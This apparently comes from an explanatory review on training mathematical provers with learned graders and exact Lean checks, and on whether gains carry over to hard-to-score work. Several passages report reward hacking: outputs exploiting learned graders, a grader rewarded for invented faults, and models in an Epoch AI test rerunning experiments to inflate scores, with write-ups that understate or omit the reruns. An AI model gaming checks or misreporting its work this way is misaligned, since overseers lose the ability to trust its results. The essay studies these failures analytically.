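3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no report of a fault holds up, the label is 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to a mathematician.

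The procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It produced all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no error rate.

More reports help only with faults that the grader sometimes detects. If a single report catches a fault 10% of the time, 64 independent reports will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If a single report catches it 1% of the time, all 64 will miss it 53% of the time. If the grader never detects that kind of fault, the proof gets a label of 1 no matter how many reports the grader writes, and training on that label teaches the grader to treat such proofs as correct. R-Zero's majority votes had a similar weakness, since a wrong majority answer became the next label.

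### Olympiad and Putnam results

For the hardest problems, the final model ran a long search that began with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each separately with eight reports (preferably ones that had found faults), and wrote a new proof from each pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. If every new proof also had 64 reports, a full search would produce about 8,000 proofs and half a million reports per problem.

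Mathematicians graded the best proof of each problem:

| Contest | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The two Olympiad scores were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

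These results also roughly indicate how reliable the grader was after training. The proofs of all 20 solved problems passed all 64 checks. For the four unsolved problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging because a search through thousands of candidates could easily turn up a wrong proof that the grader accepts. But four problems are far too few to estimate how often wrong proofs pass.

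Other comparisons by Shao and colleagues are weaker evidence because they were scored by the trained grader. On 91 problems of Chinese league standard, their DeepSeek model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject, but it had been trained to score well with this grader or earlier versions of it, and the other two had not.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached gold level at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues call Google DeepMind's result an existence proof that language models can verify complex proofs. But the contest tested the system's proofs, not its ability to judge them. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether a system trained with a learned grader, an exact one, or both.

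Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems, a year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver. Learned and exact checking therefore led to the same number of solved problems. This is weak evidence about which kind of reward trains a better prover, because the systems had different starting models, training data and amounts of computation. A fair test would be to train one model twice on the same problems, once with each kind of reward.

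### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgements only if they separate its good outputs from its bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this condition a measure, the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the outputs that the judge keeps − accuracy of all outputs.

(Their general definition lets the judge give outputs different weights instead of keeping or dropping them.) Suppose a share p of a model's answers to a question is correct, and the judge accepts a share c of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

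gap = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f) − p.

With p = 40%, c = 90% and f = 30%, two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is about 27 percentage points. A sound verifier has f = 0, which always gives the largest possible gap, which is 60 points in this example.

The gap is positive whenever c is larger than f, which is the same condition that Rad and colleagues found for learning from random errors. A model therefore doesn't have to be better at judging than at producing, though the condition is often summarised that way. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and a judge is right only 60% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, 93% of the accepted answers are correct. However, such a small gap is easily lost if the wrong answers become more persuasive.

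Song and colleagues measured the gap in language models from 2023 and 2024, mainly on school mathematics. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged them all. The smallest models had no gap under nearly all the judging methods, although they answered some questions correctly. With the more stable methods, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy. When one model judged another, a stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger writer narrowed it because its errors were harder to spot.

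The gain from judging also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time but gained less than one point from judging its answers. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, judging raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, even though a few lines of code can check a sudoku perfectly. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a learned judge.

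Repeated training closed the gap within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but with many attempts per question, the models solved a smaller share of questions at least once. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge misgraded rare correct answers, so training removed them.

This history explains why Shao and colleagues keep retraining their grader. Song and colleagues prompted models to judge their answers, whereas DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs and used more computation on judging as the proofs got harder. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the final prover made 32 separate attempts at each problem, revising its proof up to seven times per attempt. The proofs it rated highest scored well above its average. This is a generation-verification gap in a newer model, but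 the scores came from DeepSeek's own grader, not from known answers.

### Can retraining keep up with exploitation?

In several experiments, outputs became better at passing a learned check without actually improving. In the self-play on school mathematics mentioned earlier, a judge accepted more and more answers although they became no more correct. Song and colleagues saw a milder form without any training, in knockout tournaments where a model compared pairs of its own answers. The gain per round generally shrank because a growing share of the surviving answers had benefited from the judge's errors. DeepSeek's grader was also open to this kind of failure before the second check was added, because it could earn full reward for invented faults.

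The usual response is to retrain the grader on the prover's latest proofs, so that an exploit stops working soon after the prover finds it. The contest results suggest this can work for at least a few rounds. Combining different checks may also help. Song and colleagues found that keeping only answers that passed three kinds of judgement gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each kind alone.

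Retraining against an exploit still requires a way to identify it. KataGo's defenders could do this automatically because a successful attack counted as a loss under the rules of Go, yet new attackers kept finding weaknesses. A wrong proof that fools every run of a learned grader is recorded as a success. Mathematicians could find such proofs by reading a random sample of those with top scores. DeepSeek's procedure sends people only some of the disputed proofs, so they don't see the undisputed errors, which are the most dangerous.

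### Formal checking after discovery

A research team can also let a model work in ordinary language and then formalize the finished proof in Lean. In December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem together with a Lean version.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. An invariant subspace is one that the transformation maps into itself, as a globe's rotation does with its axis. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace.

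*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model working on the invariant subspace problem read a construction from a related OpenAI result on 5 November and had a proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. The paper is five pages long, and two further checkers accepted the main theorems of the Lean version.

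Human readers had mixed success checking earlier proofs on this problem. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer, but a gap came to light within days. A 2023 preprint by Per Enflo also argued for the opposite answer, and three years later mathematicians had neither accepted it nor settled whether it was correct. The Lean proof rules out that answer, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the problem.

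For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three checkers and traced every definition in the statement. The auditors confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. This makes the theorem false, since every transformation of the kind it describes has invariant subspaces that aren't closed, and Lean rejected the proof.

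The Lean version and the paper differ in places. For example, each constructs the transformation as a limit in a different sense. Lean checks its own version from start to finish, so these differences don't weaken the theorem, but they do mean that Lean hasn't checked every line of the paper.

Formal versions matter more when a proof is long or badly written. Quanta Magazine describes a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, on whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid criticised it as very poorly written. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude was used to make an even larger proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, and that more than 175,000 of its modules passed formal checks.

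*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields, all from an unreleased OpenAI model. Only some have Lean versions, and OpenAI warns that some of the others "could have issues".

### What the order of work reveals about training

A proof found in ordinary language and checked in Lean afterwards doesn't show that the model learned without exact rewards. A model could train on millions of Lean proofs and then write its discoveries in prose, or it could train on prose alone, with a learned grader, and have another model translate its best proofs into Lean. Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Anthropic hasn't even given the exact name of the model behind the invariant subspace result.

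The order of work shows that the reliability of the result needn't depend on the training. If a learned grader led the model toward wrong approaches, that wasted computation, but Lean would still have rejected any proof of a false theorem. One success doesn't show how many wrong proofs came before it, so we can't use it to estimate the error rate of the model or of any grader.

Late checking can also provide training data. If Lean accepts a faithful translation of a proof, that is strong evidence that the original is correct, so the original can be used to train a prover or a grader. A failed translation is harder to interpret, because the proof may be wrong or just difficult to formalise.

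Formalising a long proof still takes a lot of computation. Anthropic reports that a team of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. The agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's proof and used about six billion output tokens from a general-purpose model.

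## Whether training on checkable answers helps where answers cannot be checked

A mathematician can formalise a model's proof in Lean to check it, but nobody can do the same for a research plan or a philosophical argument. The hope that training on checked answers will help with such work combines two claims: that the training gives a model abilities it lacked, and that whatever the training adds carries over to tasks without a check. The second could be true even if the first is false, since a model that only became more reliable at what it could already do might also write better research plans.

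### What a pass@k curve measures

Researchers usually test the first claim by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Here is an invented test with three problems:

| Problem | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% |
| B | 3% | 30% |
| C | 0.6% | 0 |

These pass rates give the following curves:

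| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 43% | 80% | 99.9% |
| After training | 40% | 66% | 67% | 67% |

Training more than tripled the chance that a single answer is right. But the trained model never solves C, so the original model overtakes it somewhere between 10 and 100 attempts. If training had left C at 0.6%, both models would solve nearly everything in 1,000 attempts, and training would not have raised pass@1000.

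### Base models catch up with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for language models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Their main comparison used Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training rewarded only correct final answers to mathematics problems. Both versions of each model then received the same prompts, without worked examples.

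The trained models did better than the base models (the versions before this training) with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

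Lucky guesses could produce such a result. Yue and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. To check for this, they read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. In a set of school problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. On the AIME, the same was true for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing therefore explains little of the result, though these samples are small.

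After training, there were also more problems that the model never solved, likely because rare successes seldom contribute to training. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem during training. At a pass rate of 0.6%, the chance that at least one of the eight is right is only 5%, so problem C would contribute nothing in most rounds. Meanwhile, training on A and B would change the same network and could make C's solution even rarer. Sampling 32 answers raises the chance to 18%. When Yue and colleagues did this, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

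In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Making the trained model's answers more random recovered only part of that drop. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were among those the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

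Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. After training with each, pass@1 on held-out problems was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so pass@1 could have risen much further without the model gaining any new ability.

Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, did better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model. The comparison shows that a small model can learn new reasoning from a teacher, but not how the teacher acquired it.

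### Longer training and intermediate problems

Reinforcement learning can add abilities in some settings. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, and a random network would essentially never beat a professional, however many games it played. Yue and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can add abilities in games. They suggest that language models may lack good ways to explore a much larger space of possible answers, and they leave open whether more training would change their result.

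Liu, Diao and colleagues took up that question in *ProRL* (2025), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks, where the starting model was already strong, performance with many attempts stayed the same or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

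A model can also gain a new ability by combining steps it could already do. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, independently. It will complete the solution about once in 400,000 attempts, so the problem will almost certainly look unsolvable in a test of 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 43% of the time.

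This kind of gain depends on problems of intermediate difficulty, such as the easier inequalities in Polu and colleagues' experiment or the generated conjectures in Self-Guided Self-Play. Both loops solved problems that their baselines never solved. Yue and colleagues tested training on fixed lists of problems, so their result may reflect those lists and methods more than exact rewards in general.

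The proof that settled the invariant subspace problem in 2026 is harder to interpret. The model can't have memorised it, because no human had written it down. But a pass@k comparison would require knowing how often the model would have found the proof before reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has not reported that.

Training that makes a model succeed more often can be useful even if it adds no new ability. With an exact check, a base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is already useful, because the check identifies the correct answer. Without one, somebody has to find that answer among 999 wrong ones. Higher pass@1 is therefore most valuable where no check exists, provided the improvement carries over to those tasks.

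### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that did well on mathematics. They compared each model's gain in mathematics with its gain or loss on other tasks, including science questions, programming, planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. Some models improved on these tasks too, but others did not.

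Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. Reinforcement learning improved performance in other domains as well. Supervised fine-tuning often made the model lose general skills, and it changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

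Expert iteration resembles both methods. It trains by imitation, but mostly on solutions the model wrote itself, which are already fairly probable under the model. This should disturb the model's other skills less than imitating someone else's solutions would. But the experiment did not test this, and solutions found by a long search may be quite unlike the model's usual output.

Absolute Zero also found transfer, as training on code made its 7-billion-parameter model better at mathematics. But a program can check answers in mathematics too. Most of the other tasks in Huan and colleagues' study also have reference answers or fixed criteria, so researchers can score them easily. These results show that a model can improve on tasks that its training didn't reward, but they are weaker evidence about work where experts disagree over what a good answer is.

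### Current models on hard-to-score work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks.

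METR also tried tasks that are hard to score, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged, and rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, and that models rated the arguments less well than humans did. But the evaluation designs had improved, from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

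In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The human method trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training, and it seems to have relied on existing methods. Fable 5's new technique did not improve performance.

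This test did have a numerical score, but it was noisy and slow to obtain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best results. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points above the method's true score. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but one write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and the other left them out. Training on a score can therefore reward luck even when the program computes every score correctly.

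Finding an idea was only part of the difficulty. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reproducing the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. When a researcher there tried to automate such tasks in February, the AI failed all of them. By October, the two leading models scored 65% on average against the standard expected of employees, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task. In research tasks,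 they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which would be a serious fault in a model that had to judge its own training data.

### Why these results can't isolate exact rewards

The developers' undisclosed training methods probably combine exact checks with human ratings, learned graders, imitation of other models and a lot of ordinary text, so better evaluation designs could come from any of these. A weak result in research doesn't show that exact rewards fail to transfer either, because the model might have done worse without them.

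Checkable tasks also differ from other tasks in ways besides being checkable. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models did less well on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Newsroom America describes the METR tasks as both easier and more verifiable, so difficulty alone could explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. But AI companies had also deliberately targeted those two subjects, so progress there might have been faster even with less reliable rewards.

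The two leading models in November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but differed by 17 points on the work of Epoch's staff. Something the index barely measures must affect performance on that work. It could be a difference in training, in how the models use tools, or in how well they follow loosely worded instructions.

### A delay or a lasting gap

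People who expect broad transfer can point to the rapid gains on hard-to-score work within a year, and to the controlled experiment in which reinforcement learning on mathematics helped elsewhere. Much open-ended work also has checkable parts. A program can test the code in a research plan and a reader can confirm its calculations, even though nobody can prove that the plan is good. A model that makes fewer mistakes in these parts will write a better plan even if its judgement hasn't improved. Human ratings and learned graders can supply some of the reward for the parts that can't be checked.

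Sceptics argue that success on verifiable tasks is a poor guide to success in research, where much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to try and what the results mean. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this argument with two studies that used unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. More training on mathematics may not improve agents' research judgement if that requires feedback that takes months to arrive or that experts dispute.

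Both groups can accept the same measurements. Suppose hard-to-score skills improve as fast as checkable ones but are always a year behind. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a year's delay is a factor of about ten. A model that could handle 27-hour tasks when answers can be checked would manage tasks of less than three hours when they can't. The gap would look large at any moment but stay at about tenfold. If the hard-to-score skills had reached a ceiling, it would keep growing. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" is too coarse to distinguish these cases, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

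A more direct test would give two copies of one base model the same amount of further training, but use exact rewards for only one. At several points during training, experts would grade both copies' work on open-ended tasks without knowing which copy had produced it. A steadily growing lead for the copy with exact rewards would support broad transfer. If its lead soon stopped growing while its mathematics kept improving, the sceptics' explanation would be more likely. Huan and colleagues' experiment used the same starting model for both kinds of training, but it compared reinforcement learning with imitation, and most of its tests had known answers.
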